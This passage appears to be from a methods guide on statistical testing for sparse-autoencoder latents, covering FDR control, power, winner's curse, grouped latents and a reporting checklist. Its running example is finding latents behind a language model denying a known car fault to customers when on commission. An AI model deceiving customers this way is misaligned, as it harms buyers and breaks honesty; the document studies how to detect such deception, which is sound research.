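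n = [(z for the cutoff + z for the power) × spread / (effect − minimum effect)]²,

where the spread is the standard deviation of the latent's effect across prompts. For 80% power, the second z is 0.84.

Suppose 50 of the 2,000 survivors have an effect of 0.05, and the researchers hope to find 40 of them. At an FDR of 5%, the Benjamini–Hochberg cutoff for 40 findings is 40/2,000 × 0.05 = 0.001, or a z of 3.09. A reasonable guess for the spread is 0.2, roughly the value if a latent changes the lead by 1 in one scenario out of twenty and does nothing in the rest. The search then needs (3.93 × 0.2 / 0.03)², or about 690 pairs.

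However, the latents are correlated and all the tests use the same prompts. The Benjamini–Yekutieli version works under any correlation but divides the cutoff by 8.2, which raises the number to about 900. (The e-BH procedure also allows any correlation.)

| Effect | Spread | Benjamini–Hochberg | Benjamini–Yekutieli | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.2 | 100 | 130 | 150 |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 690 | 900 | 1,070 |
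| 0.05 | 0.4 | 2,750 | 3,620 | 4,260 |
| 0.03 | 0.2 | 6,180 | 8,130 | 9,590 |

The 1,000 test pairs are therefore enough for effects of 0.05 but far too few for effects of 0.03. Doubling the spread quadruples the number of pairs needed, so it helps to estimate the spread beforehand by patching some latents on the discovery pairs. Méloux and colleagues found that effects vary a lot from prompt to prompt even when each is measured exactly, so a guess at the spread could be far too low.

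Some latents may be active on too few test prompts to support any conclusion. In one attempt described in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*, the top tokens of the twelve latents that looked most selective occurred only 3 to 29 times in the held-out text. The researchers should list such latents as untested, since failing the test is little evidence against them.

They may also run out of computing time before testing all 2,000. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) presents an algorithm for a similar problem, in which an AI agent proposes and tests hypotheses about how another model behaves. When the budget runs out, the algorithm applies e-BH to the hypotheses the agent has tested. The paper also reports that many searches without such a procedure have a poor FDR.

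The last 1,000 pairs are for measuring the effects of the latents that pass. Estimates from the test pairs are too high on average, a bias called the winner's curse, because a latent is more likely to pass when noise raises its estimate. With the Benjamini–Yekutieli cutoff, a latent whose true effect is 0.035 would pass about one time in ten, and its estimate would average 0.046 when it did. In simulations by Neufeld and colleagues, an ordinary 90% confidence interval for the highest-scoring candidate contained the true value less than 1% of the time when no candidate had an effect. Measuring 40 latents again on new pairs takes only 40,000 runs.

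The researchers should also patch each latent they find on prompts where the car has no faults. If this increases the chance of a "No" just as much, the latent may only promote that answer, in which case "lying" is the wrong label.

### Testing groups of latents

If an SAE has split a concept across several latents, each latent's effect may fall below the minimum. The researchers could therefore sort the 2,000 surviving latents into, say, 500 groups and patch each group as a whole.

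Researchers should form the groups of latents using only the discovery prompts. Correlated activations are a natural criterion, but absorption can produce related latents that are never active together, so it makes sense to also compare the latents' directions.

With grouping, a discovery means that a group has a joint effect above 0.02, though some of its members may do nothing. To make claims about individual members, the researchers can add a second stage, as *stageR* does for genes and the transcripts each gene produces. If 50 of the 500 groups pass at an FDR of 5%, they test the members of each of those groups at a level of 0.05 × 50/500 = 0.005. With four members per group and a Bonferroni correction, each member needs a p-value below 0.00125.

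The 5% then limits the expected share of reported groups that contain any false claim, whether about the group or about a member. The share of false claims about individual latents can be higher, because one group may contain several of them.

### Checking what the screen discarded

The FDR does not cover the 998,000 latents that the screen removed. Suppose the researchers patch 1,000 of them, chosen at random, and find no effect above the minimum. They can interpret this result with a rule from *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995), an article for surgeons who have not yet had a particular complication. If an event has not occurred in n cases, the upper 95% confidence limit for its probability is about 3/n.

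Here the limit is 0.3%, because if 0.3% of the discarded latents had an effect, a sample of 1,000 would include none of them only 5% of the time. That is still 2,994 of the 998,000 discarded latents, and it assumes that patching always detects a real effect. If patching detects only 80% of real effects, the limit rises to about 3,700 latents.

If the screen missed only a few important latents, a random sample of 1,000 discarded latents will almost always contain none of them. If it missed ten, for example, the sample would include one only about 1% of the time. To show that at most 100 remain, the researchers would have to patch about 30,000 discarded latents without finding an important one. To show that at most ten remain, they would have to patch about 250,000.

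Stratified sampling puts more of the effort where misses are likely. One such place is just below the cutoff, and another is among latents whose attribution scores look unreliable, for example because the output curves sharply. The researchers might divide the discarded latents as follows:

| Stratum | Latents | Patched | Upper limit if none has an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the cutoff | 10,000 | 2,000 | 15 |
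| Unreliable attribution score | 50,000 | 2,000 | 75 |
| All others | 938,000 | 1,000 | 2,814 |

If the ten missed latents are all just below the cutoff, this sample has an 89% chance of including at least one. But the limit for the last stratum is still nearly 3,000, so stratifying makes misses easier to find without giving much more assurance when the researchers find none. Asiaee saw a similar pattern in tests on an image classifier. Certifying that a reduced network was accurate enough took a median of 3,800 samples when sampling concentrated on likely failures, and 1,217 when it was random.

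Researchers have to weight any misses they find by how heavily they sampled each stratum. Four misses among the 2,000 latents just below the cutoff would suggest about 20 in that stratum, because each patched latent represents five. If the main search had produced 40 findings, an estimated 20 misses would be a good reason to lower the cutoff and test the additional latents on new prompts.

The random-subset test from AtP* instead bounds the size of the largest missed effect, but it assumes that effects roughly add up.

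### What to report

Readers need enough detail to work out what the 5% refers to. In a checklist, Asiaee asks researchers to state which prompts and interventions a score averages over, and to say so if they have not corrected for scanning many components. *Position* (2026) argues that papers making causal claims about a model should also list the assumptions behind those claims, test at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if the main assumptions failed.

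| Item | In this illustration |
|---|---|
| Behaviour and outcome | Denying a known fault; lead of "No" over "Yes" |
| Prompts | Varied sales scenarios, one pair from each |
| Contrast and intervention | Commission against salary; latent set to its commission value in the salary run |
| Candidates | 1,000,000 latents from a named SAE, with the share of the effect left in its error term |
| False discovery | A latent, or group, with an average effect of at most 0.02 in either direction |
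| Split | 500 discovery, 1,000 test and 1,000 estimation pairs; date the rules were fixed |
| Screen | The 2,000 largest attribution scores |
| Tests | All 2,000 latents or 500 groups, including any repeated or abandoned tests |
| Error control | FDR of 5%, Benjamini–Yekutieli |
| Power | About 86% for an effect of 0.05 and a spread of 0.2, among latents that survive the screen |
| Effect sizes | Estimates and intervals from the estimation pairs only |
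| Untested latents | Number active on too few test prompts |
| Discarded latents | Number patched, number with an effect and upper limit, for each stratum |
| Assumptions | For example, that real sales conversations resemble the scenarios; how the researchers checked this |
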